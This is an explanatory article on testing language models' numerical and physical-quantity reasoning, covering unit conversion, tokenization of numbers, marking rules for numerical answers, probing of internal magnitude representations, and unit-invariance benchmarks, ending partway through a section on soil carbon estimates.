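# Testing whether language models can reason about numerical and physical quantities

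## Quantities, units and how a model's answer is marked

A physical quantity is a number with a unit, such as 110 cm or 2 kW. Engineers, nurses and scientists use quantities every day, and many now give part of this work to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Doing it well takes several abilities, and a model can have one without another. It may correctly judge which of two numbers is larger but add metres to centimetres without converting, or convert every unit correctly but apply the wrong equation. Researchers have built tests for each of these abilities. The tests contain different kinds of questions and use different rules for marking answers, and the marking rules affect the scores more than one might expect.

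### Quantities, units and dimensions

NIST, the US standards institute, writes the value of a quantity as a number times a unit, which is an amount that people have agreed to count in. So 1.2 m means 1.2 times one metre, and it is the same length as 120 cm because the number is a hundred times larger and the unit a hundred times smaller. ISO's *Quantities and units*, part of the international vocabulary of measurement, reserves "quantity" for the property itself (such as the length of a certain rod) and calls the number with its unit the "value". Huang, He and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Quantitative Reasoning Skills of Large Language Models through Dimension Perception*, use "quantity" for the number and unit together, which is more convenient when discussing written answers.

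Their example shows why the unit matters. A text gives LeBron James's height as 2.06 m and Stephen Curry's as 188 cm. Anyone who compares only the numbers will conclude that Curry is about ninety times as tall as James.

The dimension of a quantity is the kind of thing it measures, whatever the unit: length, mass, time, or a combination such as length divided by time, which is speed. Metres and centimetres have the same dimension because both measure length, unlike metres and seconds. One can add, subtract or compare only quantities of the same dimension. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so an answer a thousand times too large is off by three orders of magnitude.

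### A kettle, step by step

How long does a 2 kW kettle take to heat 1.5 litres of water from 20 °C to 100 °C, ignoring heat losses? This problem is easy, but solving it takes nearly all the steps that harder problems require.

1. *Choose the physical model.* All the electrical energy goes into warming the water. The energy needed is the mass m, times the specific heat capacity c (the energy that warms one kilogram by one degree), times the temperature rise ΔT. Power P is energy per second, so the time is t = mcΔT/P.
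2. *Fill in missing facts.* The question gives a volume where the formula needs a mass, and it does not give c at all. A litre of water has a mass of about 1 kg, and c for water is about 4,186 joules per kilogram per degree.
3. *Convert units.* A power of 2 kW is 2,000 watts, or 2,000 joules per second. The temperature rise is 80 degrees, in Celsius or in kelvin.
4. *Calculate.* 1.5 × 4,186 × 80 = 502,320 joules. Divided by 2,000, that gives 251.16.
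5. *State the unit.* Joules divided by joules per second leave seconds, so the answer is about 251 s, or 4 minutes 11 seconds.
6. *Check plausibility.* Kettles take a few minutes, so the answer is believable.

Steps 1 to 3 formulate the problem by turning a described situation into an equation with values in it. Step 4 is the calculation.

If someone skips the conversion and enters the power as 2, the formula gives 251,160, which in seconds is about 2.9 days. A distinction made by NIST explains the mistake. The formula t = mcΔT/P relates quantities, so it holds in any units. An equation that relates only their numerical values holds only for particular units, and a power in kilowatts needs an extra factor of 1,000 in the denominator. Checking dimensions would not catch the mistake, because kilowatts and watts measure the same kind of quantity. Step 6 does catch it, but that step requires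 some idea of how long kettles take.

### What a language model does with the numbers

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. It takes in and produces text as tokens, which are short strings from a fixed list, and it generates an answer one token at a time. Models differ in how they split numbers into tokens. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) gives the example of 347, which some models take in as a single token and others as 3, 4 and 7 separately. This affects addition, because a model with three-digit tokens has to produce a whole three-digit sum in one step, while a model with single-digit tokens has to produce only the next digit at each step.

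Single-digit and multi-digit number tokens are both common. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (2026) lists Llama 3 and DeepSeek-R1 among the model families with multi-digit tokens, and Mistral, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 among those with single-digit tokens. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that OpenAI's open models have a token for every number of up to three digits. The unit takes one or more additional tokens. This encoding does not link "2 kW" to "2,000 W", so the model must have learned that they are equal.

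The reasoning setting, which governs how much intermediate working a model may generate before it answers, can change a test's result a good deal. Ni (2026), in *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, gave Google's Gemini 3, since succeeded by Gemini 4, a set of elementary number tasks at its lowest and highest settings. The highest setting raised accuracy from 63.4% to 85.0% on numbers longer than the usual range, but lowered it from 92.5% to 86.4% on numbers of familiar length. It also used 21 times as many tokens per question. Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, likewise found that leading models use many reasoning tokens on basic calculations, and that splitting numbers into several tokens makes this worse. A score is therefore hard to interpret without its reasoning setting. In its guidance *Automated Evaluation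 of Large Language Models* (2026), NAAIMES, an international network on AI measurement whose members include the United States, Japan and the European Union, asks evaluators to report the setting alongside the results.

The other choice is whether the model may use tools such as a calculator, code or outside sources. In the kettle problem, code would do step 4 and a web search could supply the heat capacity in step 2. Neither would detect the error if the model entered the power in kilowatts instead of watts.

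Strong models now depend less on a calculator than they used to. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (Ran, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested models twice on 436 textbook problems in atmospheric science, once with code that the model wrote and ran and once with working in prose. For models able to write working code, the two scores differed by no more than about three percentage points. *MedPhysBench* (Nusrat, 2026) tested 12 models, without tools, on the calculations that hospital physicists do for radiation treatment and imaging. The best four (GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5) scored between 99.3% and 100%. However, those questions supply nearly every number the solver needs, so they require little of the kind of recall involved in step 2 of the kettle problem.

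### Three ways to mark a number

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a rule for marking the answers, and a model's score is usually the share it gets right. There are three basic rules for marking numerical answers.

*Exact match* accepts an answer only if it is identical to the reference answer. *Relative tolerance* accepts an answer x if its error is at most a set share b of the true value: |x − true| ≤ b × |true|. With b at 5%, the kettle answer can be from about 239 to 264 seconds. *Distance in orders of magnitude* measures how many factors of ten separate the answer from the true value, |log₁₀(x/true)|. The tester then chooses a cut-off or a sliding scale for marking. This measure suits Fermi problems, which ask for an estimate from rough facts.

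The table applies the three rules to possible answers to the kettle question, with 251 s as the reference.

| Answer | How it came about | Exact match | Within 5%, after unit conversion | Orders of magnitude off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 252 s | heat capacity rounded to 4,200 | wrong | right | 0.001 |
| 4.19 min | correct, in another unit | wrong | right | 0 |
| 279 s | allowed for 10% of the energy escaping | wrong | wrong | 0.05 |
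| 314 s | heated the water from 0 °C | wrong | wrong | 0.10 |
| 1,108 s | added 273 to the temperature rise | wrong | wrong | 0.64 |
| 251 min | wrong unit written at the end | right, if the rule compares only numbers | wrong | 1.8 |
| 251,160 s | power left as 2 | wrong | wrong | 3 |

Exact match rejects two sound answers here, and in its crudest form it accepts one that is sixty times too long. Using another language model as the marker does not necessarily fix this. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), five AI markers all gave zero to a correctly calculated answer of 9.361 yards that a human marker had given full credit.

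Multiple choice avoids the difficulty of marking a numerical answer, because the model returns a letter, but it creates a worse problem by inflating scores. Ran and colleagues gave models the same atmospheric science problems with the four options shown and with the options hidden. Showing them raised scores by 12 to 39 points, after a correction for lucky guesses. Models that had calculated a badly wrong value often picked the nearest option.

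Most recent tests therefore use relative tolerance, though the amount varies. *ABench-Physics* (2025) allows 1%, while Ran and colleagues allow 5%. In the kettle problem, someone who remembers the heat capacity as 4,000 gets 240 seconds, which passes at 5% and fails at 1%. Nusrat derived the tolerance from the questions by changing the printed inputs by up to 0.05%, measuring how far the answer moved, and adding room for rounding. The resulting tolerances range from 0.5% to 2%.

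The width of the tolerance band can determine whether a test detects a real mistake. Claude Sonnet 5.5 left out a required distance correction in 19 of 20 of Nusrat's treatment-beam calculations, which made its answers 3.0% to 6.5% too high. The 1% band for those questions excludes every such answer, but a 5% band would accept those with smaller errors.

The width of the band hardly matters for other kinds of error. When Ran and colleagues widened theirs from 5% to 20% on the set with hidden options, no model gained more than 3.4 points, although even the best of the six had failed 40% of the problems. Most wrong answers were outside even the wider band. Faulty references explain some of these failures, since an audit flagged 19 of the 67 templates behind the problems as defective.

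Relative tolerance also fails when the true answer is zero, as with the net force on a ladder at rest, because 5% of zero is zero. *PhysMent* (2026), a benchmark of simulated physics scenes, adds a small fixed margin for such cases. For temperatures, the margin depends on the unit. Five percent of 20 °C is one degree, but 5% of the same temperature in kelvin, 293 K, is nearly 15 degrees, so the same answer can be marked wrong in Celsius and right in kelvin.

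A larger drawback is that a pass-or-fail band treats all failures alike. Among the 2,100 answers from the four best models in Nusrat's test, three had a misplaced decimal point that made a radiation dose ten times too large or too small. Another used a reference temperature of 20 °C instead of the protocol's 22 °C, which shifts the dose by about 0.7%. Each of the four answers lost one mark, although a tenfold dose error would be far more serious in a hospital than a 0.7% error.

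Measuring distance in orders of magnitude does separate these errors, but it also lets large errors pass. With a cut-off of half an order of magnitude, any kettle time from 79 to 794 seconds is accepted, including the 314 seconds that results from misreading the starting temperature. This cut-off is reasonable for a rough estimate but far too lax for a dose.

*WirelessBench* (Tong, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a test built on wireless network engineering, combines the approaches. An answer within 1% gets full credit, within 5% it gets 0.9, within 10% it gets 0.7, and beyond that it gets nothing. A separate check looks for wrong units and wrong powers of ten, such as confusing dBm with dBW, two units of radio power that differ by a factor of 1,000. The check gives zero even where the number looks right, as in the "251 min" row above. A thousandfold error in the number would have scored zero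 anyway, so there the check only labels the error. The label is still informative, because 23% of all the errors recorded were of unit or magnitude.

All these rules apply only to the final answer, and a wrong method can still give a number close to the right one. Nusrat measured how often this could happen by listing 97 mistakes that a physicist might make, working out the wrong answer each would produce, and running those answers through the marking program. When a mistake's typical effect was at least twice the band, the program rejected it in 71% to 100% of cases. When the typical effect was smaller than the band, the program rejected it in at most 48% of cases, and it never rejected answers that left out either of two small corrections that the calibration protocol requires. Nusrat also found two errors in GPT-6 Luna's answers that offset each other and left the result within the band.

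## Knowing how large a number is

The plausibility check at the end of the kettle problem depends on recognising that 251,160 is about a thousand times as large as 251, which is simpler than calculating. A sense of magnitude is the ability to judge roughly how large a number is, and which of two numbers is larger, in whatever notation they are written. Arithmetic is a separate skill because it produces a new number by following a procedure. Mathematics problems also require the solver to decide which operations to use in a described situation. Bare numbers are the simplest case, because comparing quantities in different units, such as 5 miles and 50 metres, also requires a conversion.

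Models can be far better at comparing numbers than at multiplying them. Kreitner and colleagues gave eight leading models of 2025 lists of two to five numbers, some as small as 10⁻¹⁴ and some as large as 10¹⁵, and asked for the largest, the smallest or the sorted list. Every model scored at least 95.6%, even with no intermediate working. However, when the task was to choose the interval that contained a number, Llama 4 Maverick scored only 76%. In multiplication, GPT-5 at its minimal reasoning setting got 14.2% of products exactly right, to 15 significant digits. At its maximal setting it got 97.8%, but it generated about 8,700 tokens per question instead of 21.

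Skill with bare numbers does not guarantee skill with word problems, or vice versa. In Ni's tests, GPT-5.4 scored 96.8% on a set of school word problems and 76.6% on elementary number tasks of familiar length, while Gemini 3 at its lowest reasoning setting scored 26.4% on the word problems and 92.5% on the number tasks. The word-problem scores should be read with some caution. Claude Opus 4.6 did better on a version with an extra clause (85.5%) than on the basic version (75.7%), so something besides difficulty, perhaps the format of the answers, must have affected the results.

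### Why tokens make numbers awkward

To a language model, a token is only an entry in a list. The list doesn't show that 9 is smaller than 10, so the model has to learn this from text. The 9 in 9,000 is worth a thousand times as much as a 9 alone because three digits follow it. To work out place value, the model therefore has to determine how many digits follow, even though the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, may have split the number anywhere.

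Early tokenizers cut numbers almost arbitrarily. They built their lists by repeatedly merging the pairs of characters that occurred together most often in a body of text. Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, point out that such a list could give 710 a token of its own and split 711. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 instead cut every number into groups of three digits, starting from the left. This is tidier, but it puts the columns of a sum out of line:

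- 8302080 becomes 830 · 208 · 0
- 3529456 becomes 352 · 945 · 6
- their sum, 11831536, becomes 118 · 315 · 36

The 208 in the middle of the top row stands for 208 tens, while the 315 in the sum stands for 315 hundreds. Singh and Strouse put commas into the numbers, which forced the models to group the digits from the right, as people do. On additions of seven- to nine-digit numbers, this raised accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8% for GPT-3.5 and from 84.4% to 98.9% for GPT-4 (both in their March 2023 versions). Other separators, such as #, helped about as much, so the improvement came from the grouping rather than the comma.

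When the sum had more digits than either of the numbers, GPT-3.5 without commas was right only 8.25% of the time. Nearly all its wrong answers had the first three digits right and the fourth wrong. These answers had the right magnitude and were within 1% of the correct sum, so a test with a relative tolerance of 1% would have counted them as correct.

How a model splits the answer into tokens seems to matter more than how it splits the question. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* describes an experiment that varied the two separately in small models trained from scratch on three-digit addition. Models that wrote the sum digit by digit learned reliably, but those that had to produce it as a single token did not, however the question was split. Yet of 120 recent papers on numerical reasoning, only about 10% report how the models they tested split numbers.

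How numbers are split into tokens appears to affect judgments of magnitude much less than arithmetic. Kreitner and colleagues trained small models that differed only in how they encoded numbers. The models picked out the largest or smallest number 99.1% of the time with both multi-digit and single-digit tokens. They got 29.0% of multiplication problems exactly right with multi-digit tokens and 78.4% with single-digit tokens.

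The effect is harder to isolate in large models, which also differ in size, training data and much else. *The Effect of Scripts and Formats on LLM Numeracy* (2026) reports weaker arithmetic from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which uses single-digit tokens, and suggests that splitting numbers into many tokens is one cause. The results from small models indicate the opposite, and the controlled experiment deserves more weight because it avoids these other differences.

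### The "Numeracy Gaps" benchmark

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) reached a much more negative conclusion about models' grasp of magnitude in *Exposing Numeracy Gaps*. They tested ten models, all released in 2024: GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, GLM-4-Long, two sizes of Qwen2.5, and five versions of Llama 3.1 and 3.3. In their benchmark, NumericBench, models have to find, compare and summarise values in lists of numbers, stock records and weather records. These questions have eight options each, so random guessing would score about 12.5%.

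On the lists of numbers, DeepSeek-V3 had the best retrieval score, 47.2%, and Llama 3.3 had the best comparison score, 31.5%. Three undergraduates answered every question in both categories correctly. A separate set of 12,000 questions covered arithmetic on pairs of numbers with up to six digits before the decimal point and three after it. All five models tested on it made mistakes, their accuracy fell as the numbers grew longer, and they were by far the weakest at multiplication. The models did worst at counting the numbers in a string of mixed letters and digits, where GPT-4o scored 18.2% on strings of 50 characters and 4.2% on strings of 200.

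The comparison scores in NumericBench are much lower than the 95.6% or more that Kreitner and colleagues found, but the questions are very different. A typical NumericBench question asks which position holds the smallest number between positions 20 and 80 of a list. The lists average about 3,700 tokens, and the stock and weather records about 27,000. A model has to count positions and keep track of the smallest number so far over a long text, and it can fail at either task even if it compares each pair of numbers correctly.

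The categories also overlap. One retrieval question asks for the first date on which the humidity exceeded a given value, which requires comparing that value with every entry up to that date. GPT-4o scored 15.4% on weather retrieval and 64.2% on weather comparison, an odd result if retrieval is the more basic skill, as Li and colleagues hold. Their clearest evidence of a failure to judge magnitude itself is a single exchange in which GPT-4o judged −9.8 to be greater than −9.11.

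They tested no reasoning models, partly because of cost and partly because DeepSeek-R1 was unavailable at the time. Ni later ran newer models on parts of the benchmark. GPT-5.4 scored 98.3% on lists of 100 numbers, Gemini 3 at its highest reasoning setting scored 69.2%, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 33.9%. A missing sense of magnitude probably doesn't explain Claude's low score, because in another of Ni's tests Claude could accurately compare much longer decimals than GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3 could.

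### Reading a number's size from inside a model

A wrong answer alone doesn't show whether the model had no internal representation of a number's size or had one but failed to use it. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) tried to distinguish these cases by examining the internal representations of seven small models with 7 to 8 billion parameters each. They asked the models to compare numbers written in different notations, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580.

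As a model processes text, each of its layers turns every token into a long list of numbers, the hidden state. In Mistral-7B there are 32 layers, and each hidden state has 4,096 numbers. A linear probe is a formula that multiplies each of these by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

ŷ = w · h + b

Here h is the hidden state, w the list of weights, b a constant and ŷ the probe's reading. Without changing the model, researchers choose the weights so that the readings match a known property of the inputs, then test the formula on new inputs.

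In *Do Language Embeddings Capture Scales?*, Zhang, Ramachandran and colleagues (2020) tested whether language models from before chatbots had captured the typical weights, lengths and prices of objects. They found that the models held a good deal of this information, but too little for common-sense reasoning.

Yuchi and colleagues fitted their probe to the base-2 logarithm of each number, a method that Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024) had used on addition questions in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*. On this scale every doubling adds 1, so equal distances represent equal ratios. The number 570 is at 9.155, 580 is at 9.180 and 5,700 is at 12.477. The researchers took the hidden state at the last token of each number, fitted a separate probe for every layer on 8,000 questions, and tested on 1,600 others. The probe for Mistral-7B's best layer had a median error of about 2.3%.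 On numbers in real scientific papers, the median error was 19%.

An error of 2.3% is small, but 580 is only 1.8% larger than 570. Comparing two such readings is therefore no better than guessing when the numbers are close. So the researchers fitted another probe to answer the comparison directly. It takes the hidden state at the end of the whole question, after the model has processed both numbers, and returns a probability that the first number, a, is the larger:

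P(a > b) = σ(w · h + c)

The function σ maps any value to the range from 0 to 1, and c is a constant. A result above one half counts as "a is larger". This probe was right 93.5% to 98.9% of the time, depending on the model.

The researchers then asked the models the same kind of question in words, after showing them one worked example. The table gives the results in percent. Its last column shows the score after fine-tuning (further training) on the 8,000 questions used for the probes.

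| Model | Written answer | Probe | Written answer after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 50.0 | 96.4 | 95.7 |
| Llama-2-7B | 50.8 | 98.4 | 94.4 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 53.4 | 93.5 | 87.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.1 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 57.8 | 95.6 | 86.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 64.2 | 97.4 | 84.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.0 | 98.9 | 96.2 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 92.1 | no access | not tried |
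| GPT-4.1 | 94.2 | no access | not tried |

Guessing would score 50%. Mixing notations caused the errors, since Yuchi and colleagues found that models made no mistakes when both numbers were in the same notation. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) reports a similar drop in a Llama 3 model, from 99.9% on pairs of ordinary numerals to 78.5% on pairs such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight".

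### Why the probe does better than the answer

Some of the gap has little to do with numbers, because a model can simply copy the position of the correct answer in the worked example. Llama-2-7B always chose the number in that position, and when the researchers swapped the two numbers in the example, its choices swapped too. A score of 50% from such a model reflects this copying and is weak evidence of how well it judges magnitude.

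The comparison is also uneven, because the probe was trained on 8,000 labelled questions, while the model was given one example. Fine-tuning the models on those questions raised their average written score from 57.3% to 91.6%, which cut the gap with the probes' average of 96.4% from 39 points to about 5. Before fine-tuning, the models evidently had most of the information they needed but lacked practice in using it to answer.

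The probe may be doing part of the comparison itself. It computes a weighted sum, which can subtract one value from another, so if the final hidden state contains the logarithms of both numbers, the probe can find the larger number even though the model never compared them. Yuchi and colleagues partly address this doubt. In four of the seven models, the comparison probe did much better on close pairs than a probe fitted to the difference in logarithms, which suggests that those models do compare the numbers.

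A model may not use the information that a probe can read from its hidden states. Yuchi and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and researchers can test for it by altering the hidden states and checking whether the answer changes. Zhu and colleagues did this with Mistral-7B on four-digit additions. A probe could read the value of an input number at every later position in the text, but altering the hidden states at positions other than the number's own digits had almost no effect on the model's answer. However, pushing the hidden state in the direction that the probe associated with a larger result made the model write a larger result in up to 73% of cases.

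Cacioli did a similar experiment on comparisons with a Llama 3 model. Shifting the hidden state along the direction of magnitude in an early layer changed the probability of the model's choice by 2.8 percentage points, about four times as much as a shift in a random direction. The same shift had almost no effect in a late layer, where the numbers were most neatly ordered by size. Late layers may still use magnitude in a form that a shift along one straight line cannot change.

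Low probe accuracy is just as easy to overinterpret. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports that probes built from sine and cosine waves recover whole numbers from token embeddings (the lists of numbers a model first uses to represent its tokens) much more accurately than linear probes do. A probe's accuracy is therefore only a lower bound on the information present, as *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) also argues.

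Yuchi and colleagues offer some evidence that better internal magnitudes lead to better answers. When they fine-tuned the models to satisfy the comparison probe as well as to write the right answer, six of the seven improved further and the average rose from 91.6% to 94.8%. All of this probing was on small models. GPT-4.1, a much larger model from 2025, got 94.2% right although the researchers told it to reply with only a number. It erred most often when the two numbers were close.

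### Representing a number and carrying out a procedure

Ni's survey, published in August 2026, bases a general account on this kind of split. It distinguishes two kinds of grounding, and a model could have either without the other. "Representational grounding" means that the model represents written numbers in a way that preserves their size and order and makes 0.5, 1/2 and 50% equal. "Procedural grounding" means that it carries out operations correctly, including on numbers longer than those in its training data.

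Ni sorted the tasks of an existing test set, Number Cookbook, into these two groups and ran GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 on them. Every model did better on representation, by about 19 percentage points on numbers of familiar length and 27 points on longer ones. Some of that difference would appear even if the models were only guessing, because a guess about which of two numbers is larger is right half the time, while a guessed product is almost never right. The groups also include tasks that have little to do with magnitude. Counting a number's digits falls under representation, and extracting one of them falls under procedure.

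The effect of the reasoning setting is better evidence for the split. On longer numbers, raising Gemini 3 from its lowest setting to its highest added 28.7 points on procedures but only 9.3 on representation. This makes sense because written working lets a model record carried digits and partial results, whereas recognising a number's size takes few steps.

Ni also claims, much more broadly, that leading models routinely fail at the most elementary number tasks, including simple comparisons. The evidence on comparisons is thin. The survey's standard example is a model asserting that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, but the survey doesn't name the model or its setting, and the NumericBench results it draws on come from 2024 models without extended reasoning. Ni's own tests show low scores on longer numbers, 40.2% for GPT-5.4 and 50.0% for Claude Opus 4.6, but these are averages over 44 combinations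 of task and number format, most of which aren't comparisons. Ni gives the reasoning setting only for Gemini 3, which did much better on the same longer numbers at its highest setting than at its lowest. GPT-5's multiplication score rose from 14.2% to 97.8% when only the reasoning setting changed, so the low averages for GPT-5.4 and Claude may reflect their settings more than their ability.

The claim fits arithmetic on long numbers, which models up to early 2026 often got wrong when they wrote out few or no steps. But 2025 models already got comparisons in ordinary notation almost entirely right, so the claim doesn't fit those. It is less clear whether it fits comparisons in mixed notation, because the most capable model Yuchi and colleagues tested was GPT-4.1, and several generations of stronger models have followed.

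## Comparing and converting quantities with units

A model that handles bare numbers perfectly can still make mistakes when the numbers have units. It may judge 188 cm to be greater than 2.06 m, or treat kilowatts as watts, as in the kettle problem. Researchers can test whether a model takes units into account by asking it the same question twice, in different units.

### Unit invariance

A method is unit-invariant if converting the inputs or the requested output to other units doesn't change the physical answer. Since 1.2 m and 120 cm are the same length, any correct answer that depends on that length must be the same for both.

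Restating a question in different units is an unusually well-controlled test. Changing metres to centimetres only moves the decimal point, whereas rewording a question may change its meaning slightly and using new numbers may make the arithmetic harder. The original question serves as the control for the restated one. If a model gives two different answers, at least one is wrong, so researchers can find a failure without knowing the right answer. They need the right answer only to catch a model that gives the same wrong answer both times.

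Some unit conversions make poor tests. *TrustDABench* (2026), a data analysis benchmark that restates whole table columns in other units, requires an exact conversion factor, which rules out currencies. It also requires that the change of unit affect the answer. If a question asks for the ratio of two lengths and both change from metres to centimetres, the factor of 100 cancels, and a model that ignored the units would still get the right ratio.

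The score must also not depend on the choice of unit. In *Masked Measurement Prediction*, Spokoyny, Lee and colleagues (2022) had language models fill in a missing number and its unit in sentences from Wikipedia, and measured the error in orders of magnitude. Changing from metres to feet multiplies both the predicted and the true length by 3.28, so the difference between their logarithms, and therefore the error, stays the same. Relative tolerance is also unaffected by the choice of unit, except for temperature scales with different zero points.

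### Tests on early language models

Research on numbers in text had mostly ignored units until *Do Language Models Understand Measurements?* (Park, Ryu and Choi, 2022) tested four models of the BERT family. These models predate chatbots and fill in missing words instead of continuing a text. In one test sentence, "3.5g and 3500mg are [MASK] value", the model had to fill the blank with "same" or "different". The researchers trained only the part of each model that produces the missing word. On ordinary decimals from the same range as the training examples, the four models scored 59% to 73%, compared with 57% for a network with random weights.

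The models did better at identifying the larger of two quantities, scoring 75% to 90%. This often takes only a rough idea of size, since a pair such as 1.59 mg and 3.8 g differs by a factor of more than 2,000, whereas deciding whether two quantities are equal requires converting the units.

Park and colleagues also tried removing the difficulty with a program that converted every measurement to a unit without a prefix, such as grams, before the model received the sentence. This raised BERT's score on comparisons from 81% to 88%. However, it lowered scores on another task, judging whether a medical measurement such as 85 mg/dL of glucose was normal. The score of BioBERT, a version of BERT trained on biomedical articles, fell from 87% to 78%. It had apparently learned the normal ranges in the units doctors use and could not apply them as well in other units.

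Later models also depend on familiar units. *On Generalization across Measurement Systems* (2025) reports that seven open models default to whichever measurement system is most common in the data, and that their accuracy varies considerably between systems. Models can also use units as clues to what a sentence is about. Spokoyny and colleagues point out that inches per year usually describe the total rainfall in a region and metres per second the speed of the falling drops, although both units measure speed. Converting a quantity to a different unit may make it much less familiar to a model trained on text, even though the physical quantity is the same.

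### 110 cm or 1.2 m?

Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, studied how models go wrong on comparisons such as 110 cm against 1.2 m. They needed a measure of how close two quantities are, whatever their units. Call the two numbers r₁ and r₂, and let s₁ and s₂ be the sizes of their units in some base unit, such as the metre. The left-hand quantity is larger if r₁s₁ is greater than r₂s₂, or in other words if the ratio of the two is above 1. The logarithm of that ratio is the Quantity Margin:

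QM = (log₁₀ r₁ − log₁₀ r₂) + (log₁₀ s₁ − log₁₀ s₂)

The first bracket is the number difference and the second is the unit difference. A positive margin means that the left-hand quantity is larger, a negative one that the right-hand quantity is. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, with the metre as the base unit:

- number difference: 2.041 − 0.079 = 1.962
- unit difference: −2 − 0 = −2
- margin: 1.962 − 2 = −0.038, or about −0.04

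So 1.2 m is slightly larger than 110 cm. Restating 110 cm as 1,100 mm raises the number difference to 2.962 and lowers the unit difference to −3, but the margin stays at −0.038. Changing units changes both differences without affecting the margin.

Sasaki and colleagues tested seven open models from the Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families on lengths and masses, with numbers from 0.001 to 10,000. The models had to name the larger or smaller quantity without any working. Qwen3-4B-Base, the smallest, had an error rate of zero to two decimal places when one quantity was 10 to 100 times the other. Its accuracy fell to about 92% when the ratio was between 3.2 and 10, and to between 75% and 79% when it was below 1.6. Guessing would give 50%. All seven models had the same pattern, and they tended to do worse when one quantity was metric and the other imperial.

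Errors on close pairs are unsurprising. GPT-4.1 also erred most often on close pairs in Yuchi and colleagues' experiments, which involved no units. A model that converted both quantities to metres but stored the results imprecisely would make such errors too. The errors on pairs with ratios between 3.2 and 10 are more surprising, but they do not show which method produced the answers either.

### Separate cues from the number and the unit

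To investigate the method, Sasaki and colleagues built surrogate models, simple formulas that predict a language model's preference between two quantities. They measured this preference as the average log-probability per token of the left-hand quantity minus that of the right-hand one. They fitted formulas, each using different information about the two quantities, to 20,000 comparisons and tested them on 5,000 others.

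The table shows how well the formulas predicted Qwen3-4B-Base's preferences between metric lengths. R² is the share of the variation that a formula explains. It is 1 for perfect prediction and about 0 for a formula no better than always predicting the average. Close pairs are those with a margin between −0.2 and 0.2. The last column is for small neural networks, which can fit straight lines, curves and steps.

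| Information in the formula | All pairs | Close pairs | Close pairs, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which number is larger and which unit is larger | 0.82 | 0.76 | not tried |
| Number difference and unit difference | 0.71 | 0.06 | 0.74 |
| Both lengths, converted to one unit | 0.69 | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| Quantity Margin | 0.69 | 0.02 | 0.36 |

When two lengths are close, two crude cues, which number is larger and which unit is larger, explain 76% of the variation in the model's preference. The margin between the lengths, which determines the right answer, explains 2%. When the model compares 110 cm with 1.2 m, for example, the number cue favours 110 cm and the unit cue favours 1.2 m, so its choice depends on which cue has more weight, and the exact values hardly matter. When one length is much greater than the other, the cues conflict less often or one clearly outweighs the other, so the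 answer is usually right.

The 2% figure exaggerates the contrast. The formula is a straight line fitted to all pairs, and its prediction barely changes over such a narrow range of margins. Even a model that always answered correctly could score badly here if its preference jumped abruptly at zero. The neural networks can fit such a jump, so they avoid this problem, and with them the margin's R² rises to 0.36.

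Their results are still strong evidence against unit invariance. If a model's preference depended only on the two lengths, a network given both lengths should predict it well, but that network also reached only 0.36. The network given the number difference and the unit difference reached 0.74. The preference must therefore depend on how the text divides each length between number and unit, and restating a length in another unit changes that division.

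The two crude cues do not work for close pairs that mix metric and imperial lengths, where a formula using only these cues had an R² slightly below zero. Adding the size of the differences to the formula raised the R² to 0.30. Some other property of the units must matter in those comparisons.

Sasaki and colleagues next checked whether the model uses these differences by altering its hidden states. They searched the hidden state for directions that correspond to the number difference and others that correspond to the unit difference. Then they took one comparison and overwrote its number difference with that of a second comparison and its unit difference with that of a third. If the new number difference is −1 and the new unit difference is +2, their sum is +1, so the altered model should choose the left-hand quantity, whatever it chose before.

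The altered model made the predicted choice 89% of the time, against 50% by chance. The figure was 81% when the researchers searched instead for directions that correspond to the two converted lengths, and close to chance with random directions. The eight-point gap favours the account based on separate cues, but the 81% figure suggests that the model also represents the converted lengths to some extent. Sasaki and colleagues accept that rough cues and exact conversion may coexist in the same model.

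The models in this experiment are small, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and they had to answer immediately. The researchers also looked at some outputs from a version of Qwen3-4B that writes out its reasoning. When asked to compare 4.597 cm with 46.431 mm, which differ by only 1%, it converted the first length to 45.97 mm and chose correctly. The researchers do not report how often this version succeeds.

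### Soil carbon in equivalent units

Much larger models also have trouble with restated units, at least under some conditions. *How Reliable Are Large Language Models for Soil Organic Carbon Assessment?* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven commercial models on three tasks from Australian farming. Five had reasoning switched off, and the other two, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6, ran at their lowest available reasoning setting. None could use a calculator, code or outside sources.

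One task was to estimate the concentration of organic carbon in the top 10 cm of soil at 308 paddocks. The measured values had a median of 18 grams of carbon per kilogram of soil. When the models had little more than the location, their average errors were 8.8 to 11.5 g/kg. Adding the soil's density, nitrogen content, acidity and other data reduced the errors to 3.6 to 10.0 g/kg, though the models still underestimated carbon in the richest soils. A random forest, a standard statistical method, had an error of 3.1 g/kg with the same data, but the researchers had trained it on measured values from paddocks in other areas.

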